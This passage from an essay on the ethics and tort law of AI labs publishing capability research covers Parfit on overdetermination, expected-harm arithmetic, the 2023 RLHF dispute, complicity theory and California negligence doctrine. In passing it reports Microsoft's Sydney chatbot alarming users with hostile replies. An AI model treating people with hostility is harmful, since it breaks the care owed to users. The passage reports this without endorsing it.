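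Lab A is in the gunmen's position if another developer, Lab D, posts the same method on the same day and Lab B could have caught up by using either paper. More often, Lab D would have published a month later but drops its plan when it sees Lab A's paper, which makes it more like a gunman who never fired. Parfit also needed a rule for who belongs to a group that does harm, since otherwise anyone could be added to it. He proposed that the group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Lab C could have prevented the accident alone by finishing its tests, so the rule includes Lab C and excludes Lab A if it was certain to be replaced. The rule is therefore of limited use to Lab A's critics.

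Parfit later gave up the appeal to groups. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are enough, if acts are judged by what the agent had reason to believe. He illustrates this with miners trapped by rising water in one of two shafts. Closing the first floodgate saves ten men if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine in either case. If the men are equally likely to be in either shaft, the rescuers should close the third gate, even though closing one of the other two would certainly save ten.

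Most of the difficulty about the gunmen then disappears. If neither knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was killing someone, so each acted wrongly. If they had agreed to shoot, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing. The case is hard only if they had no agreement but each was certain that the other would fire. Parfit thinks that blame then depends on their motives. He also denies that blame is a fixed quantity to be divided, so two murderers do not each deserve half the blame.

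The same test applies to Lab A on the day it publishes. If it learns only afterwards that Lab D had the same method ready, it was lucky, and that does not excuse its decision. The test also applies when several labs have each found a method and expect the others to release it. On Parfit's reasoning, a lab that loses nothing by waiting should wait if there is some chance that enough of the others will too. If waiting would set the lab back and the others are certain to publish, it would accept that loss without preventing the method's release.

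### Small chances and the $12 million estimate

The expected value of an act is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. Parfit gives the example of an act with a 1/2 chance of saving twenty people and a 1/5 chance of killing five. Its expected value is 20/2 − 5/5, or nine lives saved. This method counts a large harm in proportion to its probability, however small that probability is.

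In a 1984 chapter, Parfit argued that even tiny chances should not be ignored when they affect many people or are taken many times. Suppose one vote has a one-in-100-million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and the better candidate would benefit 200 million Americans. The expected total benefit of the vote is then twice the average benefit per person, which may well justify the effort of voting. Parfit also imagined nuclear engineers who ignore every one-in-a-million risk. If a reactor has many components, and each has a one-in-a-million chance each day of causing a catastrophe, it will not be long before one of them does.

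The $12 million of expected harm in the three-lab example came from a rise of 0.12 percentage points in the risk of an accident. A 99.88 percent chance of making no difference does not cancel that figure, because it is already part of the calculation. Replaceability reduces the figure but does not remove it unless the replacement is certain:

| Chance that someone else would have published at once | Expected harm from Lab A's publication |
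|---|---|
| 0 percent | $12 million |
| 50 percent | $6 million |
| 90 percent | $1.2 million |
| 99 percent | $120,000 |
| 100 percent | $0 |

So a lab that says "it would have happened anyway" has to say how confident it is, and why.

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues against this kind of reasoning in the case of climate change. He asks whether it is wrong to take a gas-guzzling car for a Sunday drive just for fun. The climate will warm whether or not he goes, and his drive alone could never warm it, so he denies that the drive causes any climate harm. He compares it to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood. One reply is that a quart still raises the river slightly, and that some chance of making a flood worse is enough for the calculation. Lab A is also not much like the driver, because billions of people emit greenhouse gases but only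 a few developers can publish a method that lets a competitor catch up with the leaders.

Thresholds raise a more troublesome objection. The harm each bandit does can be counted in beans, but an accident either happens or it doesn't, and Lab C may cut its tests only when its lead falls below a certain point. Suppose Lab C is 12 months ahead of Lab B and will cut testing if its lead drops below six, and each new paper saves Lab B one month. If ten papers come out, Lab C would still cut testing if any one of them were withdrawn. If exactly seven come out, withdrawing any one would prevent the cut. Giving each author an equal share of the harm would therefore be wrong in both cases. Parfit reached a similar conclusion using the example of a water cart that is already full. He argued that when the effect of one more act differs from the average, the effect of that one act is what counts.

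The expected-value method still works despite this objection, but it needs more information. If Lab A knows only that the number of papers is equally likely to be anything from one to ten, the chance that its own is decisive is one in ten. If it knows that at least eight others are coming, the chance is zero. If it has good reason to expect exactly six others, its paper is almost certainly decisive. The 0.3 in the estimate, the assumed chance that Lab C reacts, should reflect whatever Lab A knows about Lab C's lead, because an industry-wide average could be much too high or much too low.

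Lab A must also discount the benefits for the chance that others would have published, and it would be cheating to discount only the harm. Suppose its method would save other companies and their customers $20 million, which is $8 million more than the harm it would cause. If there is a 50 percent chance that someone else would have published it at once, the expected benefit falls to $10 million and the expected harm to $6 million, so the difference shrinks to $4 million. As long as replaceability reduces the good and the harm in the same proportion, it cannot turn a harmful publication into a beneficial one.

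In practice, replaceability may not discount the harms and benefits of publishing equally. If the likely replacement would have left out the safety tests that Lab A includes in its paper, publishing first does some good that nobody else would have done. But only the first lab to publish gets the prestige of being first, which gives researchers a motive to believe that the harm would have happened anyway.

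### When a few months matter

The $12 million figure is based on the assumption that the publication adds a risk, because Lab C would otherwise have finished its tests. A publication might instead move the whole sequence forward, so that Lab C tests just as carefully but releases its system six months earlier. The risk of an accident is still 2 percent and its expected cost is still $200 million, but the cost comes sooner, which makes it about $3 million worse at an interest rate of 3 percent a year. Someone who dies in the accident loses six months of life because of the publication. An earlier death is not always worse for the victim, however. In one of Parfit's cases, a poisoner tricks a man into drinking something that will kill him painfully within minutes, and a second person kills him painlessly first. The man loses those minutes but escapes the pain, so Parfit denied that the second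 killer's act was worse for him. Parfit still judged the act wrong, because the second killer and the poisoner together harm the man.

Releasing a system earlier also brings any benefits sooner. If Lab C's system is worth releasing, its users get it six months early, and the earlier release may do more good than harm.

Delay is valuable when some protection is being prepared on a separate schedule. For example, outside researchers might need another 12 months to finish a test for a dangerous fault, while Lab C plans to release its system in 12 months. If competition makes Lab C release three months earlier, the test won't be ready, and the earlier date adds risk. A law that takes effect on a fixed day can create the same problem. But if the release had been planned for 30 months away, the test would still be ready in time. If the researchers can develop the test only by studying the new system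 itself, an earlier release also lets them start earlier, so they may lose nothing.

Losing a month also matters more when ten thousand researchers are working on AI safety than when a hundred are. Slower progress later can partly offset faster progress now, if the faster progress uses up easy improvements that would otherwise have arrived in a rush.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

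AI researchers argued over these points in early 2023, in a dispute about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, as a step towards making advanced AI do what people want, and his group published its first results that year. OpenAI later applied RLHF to language models, including ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

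In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF. He argued that the method was not yet very important commercially, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that as RLHF became more important, it became "increasingly overdetermined" that others would develop it. He expected safety researchers to have only small side effects on general progress, because they were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up. In a footnote he added long afterwards, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

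Christiano's defense of his work on RLHF went beyond replaceability. A commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that speeding things up is the main effect of most science and engineering. He thought researchers had to build the basic method before they could study how it fails. He also expected most useful safety work to happen when AI systems were closer to being dangerous, so losing a week in 2018 mattered little. But he conceded that the follow-up research he had planned mostly did not work on the small models of the time. He thought the best argument against the value of his work was that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF.

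Three weeks later, the AI safety company Conjecture replied in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that few people worked at the leading edge of the field, and that before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure. An idea that seems obvious to one researcher may therefore not occur to anyone else for a long time. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon used this technique for a few years before it became widely known and labs began to train models to do it. Conjecture concluded that anyone who speeds up AI for the sake of safety needs an overwhelming case, because people can already gain money and prestige from speeding it up, which makes such arguments easier to believe.

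The chain-of-thought example is a good reason to distrust hindsight, but it doesn't show how long RLHF would have taken without Christiano's group. Conjecture granted that someone might have developed it eventually, but warned that if every safety researcher reasoned as Christiano did, their small accelerations would quickly add up. That is true, but it doesn't count against an honest estimate of expected harm. If a hundred researchers each bring a danger three days closer without duplicating one another's work, each is responsible for three days, and together they bring it about ten months closer.

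Conjecture also argued that progress is roughly exponential, so "a slight increase in progress now" could bring catastrophe much closer. The arithmetic does not support this. Suppose capability doubles every year and a discovery immediately raises it by 5 percent. The field then reaches any later level about 26 days sooner (ln(1.05)/ln(2) years), whether the discovery comes early or late. The discovery would have to double capability to bring those levels forward by a year. Early gains do have a larger effect if growth is faster than exponential, for instance if better AI increasingly speeds up AI research, but Conjecture did not make that case.

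The most concrete disagreement was in the comments on Christiano's post. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, or 2 to 5 percent of the total. Christiano accepted that this was possible, and guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought this money went more directly into building powerful AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which implies that the method brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's estimate for his own work was a few days. Part of this gap comes from disagreement about whether others would have done the same work without Christiano. Habryka said that the only other lab to set up its own RLHF programme was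 Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's help.

Christiano also complained that crediting every cause of the boom this way would give a total far larger than the boom itself. Another commenter pointed out that this can be legitimate. If two people found a company and neither would have done it alone, each made the whole difference. The total can also be too small. If each of two labs would have published a result had the other not, neither makes a difference individually, although the publication matters a great deal. Counterfactual contributions therefore need not add up to the total effect.

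Some evidence was available in 2023. OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-002, to imitate highly rated answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. But the successor may also have had different training data, and average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a model behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had alarmed users with hostile replies. He believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its failure as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough to sell. Christiano thought that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

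A better test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with RLHF and one to imitate good conversations, spend the same amount on each, and offer both to the public through the same website. That would show how much the method contributed to ChatGPT's success. Finding out how replaceable Christiano's group was would require internal records from Google, DeepMind and others showing whether anyone there had planned similar work before OpenAI published its papers. Even then, part of the effect would be due to the product rather than the publications, because OpenAI could have developed RLHF in secret and still released ChatGPT.

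Both men adjusted their views slightly. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50 percent after the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in two months. In his later footnote, Christiano still held that people overestimate what RLHF does in practice, but wrote that a speed-up of a few days is in some sense large and that dismissing it as unimportant would be wrong. Conjecture's post is still on its website without a correction.

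## Moral responsibility when others freely choose the harmful step

Even if nobody else would have published the method, Lab A can also defend itself by pointing out that Lab C chose to cut its tests. Nobody forced Lab C's managers to do that, and they knew what the tests were for. On this view, Lab A at most created the conditions for the dangerous choice, and the blame belongs to the people who made it.

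### Whether a free choice breaks the chain

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of this defence in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Their account also covers everyday moral thought because, as Lipton explains in *Causation Outside the Law* (1992), they held that legal principles of causation rest on distinctions people already draw in ordinary life. The main distinction, as summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that a voluntary act or a coincidence limits what people attribute to an earlier event, even if the harm would not have happened without that event. In Hart and Honoré's own example, someone drops a lighted cigarette into dry bracken and a forest burns down. If a breeze fanned the flames, the smoker burned down the forest, but if the flames were dying and a stranger deliberately poured petrol on them, the stranger did.

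In the usual formula, a later person's act breaks the chain of causation if it is "free, deliberate, and informed" and that person intends to exploit the situation the first person created. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal law, traces this to the idea in the philosophy of action that an act governed by one person's will can't also be somebody else's doing.

Lab C doesn't fit the formula well. Its decision was free and deliberate, but it didn't set out to hurt anyone, and it may not have known about the fault that the missing tests would have found. That is more like carelessness than like pouring petrol on a fire. A terrorist group that turns Llama 4 into a tool for building a bioweapon fits much better, because it knowingly exploits what Meta released. Taken literally, the formula therefore excuses Meta, which Weil thinks a court could hold liable, but does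 not clearly excuse Lab A, whose liability he thinks implausible. If Lab A is less to blame than a developer whose model terrorists use, Lab C's free choice can't be the whole reason.

In "Causing Voluntary Actions", Joel Feinberg replied to Hart and Honoré that there is nothing mysterious about one person causing another's voluntary act. He replaced their yes-or-no test with one of degree, in which the more expectable a reaction is, whether voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the causal connection. *Novus Actus and Beyond* counts a reaction as expectable if it is just the sort of thing people do, or if the first person had special information that made it likely. Feinberg also considered how strong a stimulus the second person needed. If a slight one was enough, that person's own character explains most of the act, but if only an extreme one would have worked, the act belongs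 partly to whoever supplied it.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* applies this to an English case called *Wallace*. A woman poured acid over a sleeping former lover, meaning to disfigure him so badly that nobody else would want him. He survived in constant pain, and asked for euthanasia only after doctors had ruled out any improvement. Doctors in Belgium assessed his request and lawfully ended his life. His decision was about as deliberate and informed as a decision can be, but the article argues that it was at least as much his attacker's as his own, because only the ruin of his life would have led him to make it. People disagreed even about this extreme case. The trial judge ruled that the woman had no case to answer for murder, the Court of Appeal sent the charge to the jury, and the jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

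Feinberg's two considerations can conflict in Lab C's case. If Lab C has dropped tests every time a competitor announced anything, its reaction is easy to expect, which ties Lab A more closely to the result. But almost any news would have set off that reaction, so it is due mostly to Lab C. If Lab C instead has an excellent record and drops its tests only because Lab B's progress threatens it with bankruptcy, the pressure is severe, but Lab A had little reason to expect the reaction.

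*Novus Actus and Beyond* settles one version of this problem: someone who knowingly exploits another person's weakness can't use the fact that the weakness made it easy as an excuse. If Lab A had no such aim, the predictability of the reaction and the strength of the pressure seem to bear on different judgements. Lab A could have weighed a predictable reaction against publishing, so predictability affects whether it should have published. The strength of the pressure affects how far the publication explains what Lab C did.

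### Why Lab C's blame does not use up Lab A's

Lab A's defence often depends on the unstated premise that any blame Lab C deserves reduces the blame Lab A deserves. Like Parfit, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected this premise in 1985. He denied that each person becomes less responsible when more people are responsible, and argued that a later agent's intervention does not by itself reduce the responsibility of the person who acted first.

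Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, defends this with a case in which the first person only tells the truth. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the man Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar what happened, believing there is an 80 percent chance that Omar will kill Mouzone, and Omar freely decides to do so. Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself, with the same 80 percent chance of killing him.

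In both cases Stringer directly controls only the movement of his lips or his finger. He doesn't directly control what happens next, whether it depends on a bullet or on Omar. If he is to blame for the death when he pulls the trigger, because he intended it and his act caused it roughly as he planned, then he is also to blame when he speaks. Omar's choice makes Omar fully to blame too, but it doesn't excuse Stringer.

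This argument matters for publishers because it shows that passing on true information can make someone responsible for what others do with it, but it has two limits. First, Blomberg assumes that people can be to blame for results that depend partly on luck. Someone who rejects that assumption would judge two labs alike if they published the same paper for the same reasons, even if an accident followed only one lab's publication. Second, the example depends on Stringer's intention, whereas labs that publish too freely are usually accused of recklessness (knowingly taking an unreasonable risk) or negligence (failing to notice a risk they should have noticed). Blomberg thinks that a person who recklessly or negligently brings about another's wrongdoing can also be responsible for it, but is less than fully to blame.

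Compensation, unlike blame, is a fixed total to be divided. If Lab C pays the injured people in full, Lab A owes them no compensation, but they can still reasonably be angry with Lab A. Zimmerman's point removes one reason for acquitting Lab A but doesn't show that it deserves any blame, which still depends on what it did and knew.

### Doing, enabling and failing to prevent

Someone who pushes a person into a river does harm. Someone who sells a gun to a person who then commits a murder enables harm. A bystander who does not throw a rope to a drowning swimmer fails to prevent harm. Many philosophers, though not consequentialists, think doing harm is generally worse than failing to prevent it, and tend to place enabling harm somewhere between the two.

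In *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, Mellema (2016) distinguishes enabling a harm from facilitating or condoning it. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, which applies his analysis to services for drug users, explains that enabling a harm means contributing a key ingredient to it. If Red sells Pat the gun that Pat uses to murder Zed, Red is complicit even if Pat could have bought a gun elsewhere. Facilitating a harm means making it more likely, for instance by telling Pat where to find Zed. Condoning a harm means endorsing it.

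If a terrorist uses a developer's weights to build a weapon, the developer has enabled the attack in this sense. But Lab A did not give Lab C anything it needed to skip its tests, since Lab C could always have skipped them. Lab A gave Lab B a means of catching up, and catching up is not wrong. The competition that followed gave Lab C a motive to hurry. At most, Lab A made Lab C's wrongdoing more likely.

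Making it more likely that someone else will cause harm can't be enough for complicity. If a baker opens an excellent shop, a struggling competitor across the street becomes more likely to save money on cleaning, but nobody would call the new baker an accomplice when the competitor's customers fall ill. Competing is permissible, and the competitor has its own duty to keep its kitchen clean. The case looks somewhat different if the new baker knows that the competitor has poisoned people under pressure before, though even then the obvious response is to warn the food inspectors, not to stop baking. This comparison favours Lab A, but less so as the possible harm grows, because bakers don't have to plan for the chance that a competitor will injure thousands of people.

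Philosophers do not agree on how much less serious it is to contribute to a harm than to do it oneself. *Refusing to Treat Sexual Dysfunction in Sex Offenders* observes that conventional medical morality seems to treat complicity as much less serious than doing the harm directly. For example, under the usual compromise on abortion, a doctor may refuse to perform the operation but must refer the patient to someone who will. The article holds that this convention gives complicity too little weight.

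The distinction also matters if Lab A keeps quiet, because withholding a useful method merely fails to provide its benefits. In the earlier example, a method saves people $20 million and adds $12 million of expected harm. If a harm one contributes to counts twice as much as a benefit one fails to provide, the balance shifts from $8 million in favour of publishing to $4 million against it. A weight of two is hard to justify for a contribution as indirect as Lab A's, but any weight above about 1.7 would reverse the result.

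Lab A can also fail to prevent harm after publishing. If it learns that Lab C is dropping its tests and tells nobody, it misses a chance to prevent the accident. Lab A has more reason to speak up than a bystander does, because it helped create the pressure.

### Intending and foreseeing

According to the doctrine of double effect, causing a harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even though intending the same harm would be wrong, provided the good being pursued is important enough to justify it. In the standard example, one bomber pilot attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill civilians nearby, while another kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale. Many people think the first attack may be justified and the second is murder.

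One can tell intended harm from harm that is only foreseen by asking whether the plan would fail without it. The pilot who attacks the factory would be glad to find the neighbourhood empty. If Lab A publishes to attract researchers or to make useful systems cheaper, it loses nothing when Lab C keeps all its tests. But if Lab A publishes to frighten Lab C into releasing a faulty product, its plan depends on Lab C's carelessness. In an intermediate case, Lab A wants Lab C to waste money by hurrying but would be horrified by an accident, so it intends the haste but only foresees the danger.

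*Novus Actus and Beyond* gives a reason for treating intended results more severely, even when they come about in an unlikely way. People are normally excused for results they could not have foreseen because those results gave them no reason to act differently. Someone trying to bring about a prohibited result already has such a reason. In the English case *Field*, a man secretly drugged another man for months to make him think he was losing his mind, and later encouraged him to drink himself to death. The victim knew he was drinking whisky and chose to drink it. The article argues that it is a strain to call that choice uninformed, and that the killer's long campaign to bring about the death better explains his responsibility.

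A person can hope for a harm without intending it. The article discusses a nephew who suggests a cruise to his rich uncle, hoping the ship will sink, which it does. The suggestion can't realistically count as part of a plan to kill the uncle. A researcher at Lab A who publishes a routine paper and privately hopes that Lab C will embarrass itself is in much the same position.

Consequentialists reply that the victims die whether or not anyone intended it. They can consider intention when judging a person's character, which Glover also separated from judging an act, but not when deciding whether Lab A should have published. Even those who accept double effect do not excuse every side effect, because the good must be in proportion to the harm. For an ordinary publication, then, the doctrine rules out the most serious accusation, but the benefits must still be weighed against the harms.

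### Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that there are many ways of being involved in someone else's wrongdoing and that some are much worse than others. Their short summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. On this definition, people who commit the wrong together are more than complicit, while those whose involvement has no causal effect are less than complicit, however unpleasant their behaviour.

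Lepora and Goodin's minimum standard for complicity has three parts, according to the blogger georgia15's reading notes, *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*. The contribution must not be involuntary or accidental. The contributor must know, or be culpable for not knowing, both that the act contributes to what the other person does and that what the other person does is wrong. The contributor need not share the wrongdoer's purpose, so a lab that publishes for entirely good reasons can be complicit if it could and should have known what the publication would lead to.

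Someone who meets this standard owes a justification for their contribution, but may have a good one. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid organisations fed and treated refugees in camps dominated by the army that had carried it out. The army diverted some of the aid and sheltered behind the refugees. Lepora and Goodin hold that the organisations contributed to this abuse, and knew or should have known it, but were still right to give medical help at the height of a cholera epidemic. Publishing a method that helps thousands of careful developers and a few reckless ones can raise the same kind of conflict between helping people and contributing to harm.

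How much blame a complicit person deserves depends on four factors:

- Responsibility: whether the contribution was voluntary, and whether the person knew or should have known that it contributed to a wrong.
- Badness: how bad the main wrong is.
- Contribution: how much the act contributed, or might have.
- Shared purpose: how far the contributor wants what the wrongdoer wants.

An act's badness is separate from how much blame the wrongdoer deserves. In one of the book's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse act, but he acts under duress, so Sam is more to blame. By the same reasoning, if Lab A tricked Lab C into a panic by exaggerating its own results, Lab C's partial excuse would not reduce Lab A's blame.

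The contribution factor covers several things, of which centrality is the most precise. Centrality is the proportion of the ways the wrong could happen, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is necessary. On the earlier illustrative figures, Lab A's publication is necessary in about 6 percent of the possible accidents. Contribution also depends on whether the act is reversible, which publication is not, and on proximity, which is how many chsance events and choices lie between the act and the wrong. Several lie between Lab A's paper and the accident.

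Lepora and Goodin answer Hart and Honoré in their discussion of proximity. In the passage that georgia15 reproduces, they say that later choices reduce a contributor's responsibility by making the wrong less certain to occur, just as chance events do. Lab C's free decision therefore adds uncertainty but has no special power to break the causal chain. But if this is the only reason proximity matters, centrality already accounts for it, because centrality weights each path by its probability. Reducing Lab A's responsibility again for distance would count the same uncertainty twice.

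The blog post *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the formula in arithmetical form:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The scores below are illustrative. Badness is 0.9 throughout because Lab C's system injured people, and responsibility is 0.6 because Lab A acted voluntarily but could only partly foresee the outcome.

| What Lab A does | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
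|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the method for ordinary reasons | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.027 |
| Hands it privately to a lab that it knows to be reckless, which then causes the harm | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Publishes it partly to make Lab C careless | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.147 |

On these numbers, the private handover is ten times as bad as ordinary publication. It is probably worse than that, because Lab A knows what sort of company it is dealing with and its responsibility score should rise too. Raising that score to 0.9 gives a result of about 0.41.

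Some conclusions of this kind do not depend on the exact numbers. The private handover scores at least as high as ordinary publication on every factor, so it comes out worse under any scores that keep this order. Under the formula, Lab A also bears no responsibility, and therefore no blame, if it could not have known that its paper would contribute to a wrong, however terrible the accident.

But the size of the result means very little. No instrument measures badness, and a score of 0.27 does not justify ten times the punishment that 0.027 does. The scores also depend on how we describe the wrong. Suppose the wrong is Lab C's decision to cut its tests, not the accident. In the earlier estimate, the publication created a 24 percent chance of that decision (0.8 × 0.3). If there was another 24 percent chance that Lab C would have cut its tests anyway, the publication is necessary in half the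 cases, so the contribution score is 0.5 instead of 0.05. The badness score should then be lower, because most skipped tests don't injure anyone, but no one knows by how much.

Adding shared purpose as a separate term also produces odd results. A lab that eagerly shares a reckless company's aims, with a score of 0.5, but contributes almost nothing gets a blame score of about 0.3. That is more than the lab that handed over the method gets at the original responsibility score. And because the shared-purpose term leaves out badness, sharing a petty thief's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's. A reviewer of the book, in *On Complicity and Compromise, Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, found the framework "a bit clunky" but useful for thinking through a predicament. That seems right, because the framework is really a checklist, even though its entries look like numbers.

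The formula leaves out the benefits of publication, too. Philosophers call the blame it measures pro tanto, meaning other considerations may outweigh it. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the account to fertility doctors whose clinics promote expensive extras of little proven benefit. They argue that a complicit doctor owes a moral response, such as challenging the practice or reducing her own part in it, and that her response helps determine whether she deserves blame overall. A lab that publishes a risky method for good reasons would likewise owe people an explanation and some effort to limit the damage.

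### What scientists have a duty to foresee

Much of this depends on what Lab A should have known, and that depends on what one may expect of scientists. Lepora and Goodin observe that special duties increase blame. In the example given in georgia15's notes, every competent swimmer on a beach may be to blame for letting someone drown, but the lifeguard is more to blame. People disagree about whether researchers are like lifeguards, other swimmers, or people whose job gives them a reason to stay out of the water.

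In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that scientists share everyone's duty not to be reckless or negligent, and that the value of knowledge does not exempt them from it. They are expected to foresee only what others in their field could reasonably have foreseen, but this can still demand a lot of them because they know more about their work than outsiders do. Scientists could have somebody else consider the consequences, but Douglas pointed out that they would then lose autonomy, because that person would need the power to interfere in their work.

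In *Scientists and Social Responsibility* (1947), the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that scientists should pursue knowledge freely and that society should control its uses. He said that if he had to ensure that people used his discoveries only for good, he would have to spend his life forecasting their applications and lobbying for laws, and he had no particular talent for either. This argument has some force, since an expert on training methods may know nothing about Lab C's finances or how its managers behave under pressure.

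But a division of labour works only if others do their part. Lab A can reasonably leave Lab C's conduct to a regulator that makes Lab C finish its tests before a release. Without such a regulator, Lab A is relying on protection that it knows is missing. Publication is also irreversible, so society may get to decide only after the method has spread.

Biologists have debated the same problem over dual-use research, meaning work that people can use for both good and harm. Frida Kuhlau and colleagues, in *Taking Due Care* (2008), concluded that preventing bioterrorism is beyond the responsibility of life scientists. They thought it reasonable to expect scientists to consider the harmful implications of their work and to protect sensitive knowledge, but only where harm is foreseeable and highly probable. A publication that raises the risk of an accident by 0.12 percentage points falls far short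 of that standard. Lab A would still have to consider how others might use its method, but it would not have to prevent every careless reaction by a competitor. However, requiring high probability lets scientists ignore small chances of enormous harm, as Parfit's nuclear engineers did.

After a specific warning, a scientist can no longer claim not to have foreseen the danger. Early in 1939, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, Leo Szilard urged other physicists to withhold results that might help someone build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its measurements anyway. The group could still argue that publishing was right, but not that nobody could have seen the danger. Likewise, if Lab A's own staff tell its managers that Lab C is close to abandoning its tests, the managers can't excuse themselves or the company by pointing out that the paper's authors didn't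 know, though the authors themselves may be blameless.

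## Testing a negligence claim: duty, cause and remoteness

Suppose hospitals use Lab C's system to set drug doses, and a fault in it gives thousands of patients an overdose. One of them, a woman in California, loses her kidneys. She would normally sue Lab C, and perhaps her hospital, but if Lab C has gone bankrupt she has a reason to sue Lab A too. Her claim against Lab A fails unless she proves every element of negligence.

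### Duty of care

California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, so judges there start by assuming that Lab A owed the patient a duty. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a RAND report (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), concludes that a general duty of this kind already applies to AI developers, even if no legislature writes special rules for them.

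Judges can still make an exception for a whole class of cases. California's test for doing so comes from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). The judge considers how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the plaintiff was injured, how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the injury, and how blameworthy that conduct was. The judge also considers whether a duty would help prevent future harm, how much it would burden the defendant and the community, and whether insurance is available.

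The patient's injury is certain, and she can argue that harm from a race was foreseeable because researchers have published models of such races since 2013. Her weakest point is closeness of connection, because Lab B's project, Lab C's decision and the hospital's purchase all come between the paper and the overdose. Insurance also counts against her. Ramakrishnan notes that developers of general-purpose models would struggle to insure against misuse because they can't foresee the range of uses. Lab A would find it harder still to insure against faults in a competitor's product, which it can't inspect. A duty would also be difficult to confine to companies like Lab A, because a university group that publishes a useful training method can help a lagging lab just as much.

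The California Supreme Court has declined to impose a duty of care even where it considered the harm foreseeable. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman became seriously ill with COVID-19. She said she had caught it from her husband, who was infected at work through his employer's carelessness. The court agreed that employers could foresee infections in their workers' households, but ruled that a duty to prevent them would place too great a burden on employers and the community. A judge could dismiss the claim against Lab A on similar grounds before a jury heard any evidence about Lab C.

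Many American courts also consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under section 7, people ordinarily have a duty of reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but a court may make exceptions for reasons of principle or policy. Under section 37, people who have not created a risk have no duty to protect others from it, with listed exceptions such as certain special relationships. Lab A would argue that Lab C created the risk. The patient would cite section 19 in reply, under which conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct.

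Her argument is stronger, because section 37 mainly protects people who merely fail to help, and publishing is an act. But Lab A has another answer in a comment on section 19, which Ramakrishnan quotes. Someone who puts up a billboard beside a highway can foresee that it will distract some drivers. Because putting up billboards is ordinary conduct, a judge should first consider whether policy allows such claims at all. Courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers needn't check whether their customers have driving licences. The same reasoning could apply to publishing research, which is at least as ordinary as putting up billboards and usually more useful.

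Other victims of the accident, such as a clinic that lost income when Lab C withdrew the system, would face a further obstacle because their loss is purely economic. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that courts are wary of such claims because the losses are hard to quantify and could expose defendants to almost unlimited liability. After a leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, the California Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost customers (*Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, 2019). This rule doesn't apply to the patient's medical bills and lost wages, because they result from a bodily injury. But if $7 billion of the accident's $10 billion cost is lost business, even successful claims against Lab A would cover at most $3 billion.

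Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional harms, such as those a customer suffers when a company's AI sales agent defrauds her. His reasons are that the system behaves much like a human wrongdoer and that existing law may leave the victim with nobody to sue. These reasons don't apply to a clinic that loses business because a supplier's product has failed.

### What careful publishing would be

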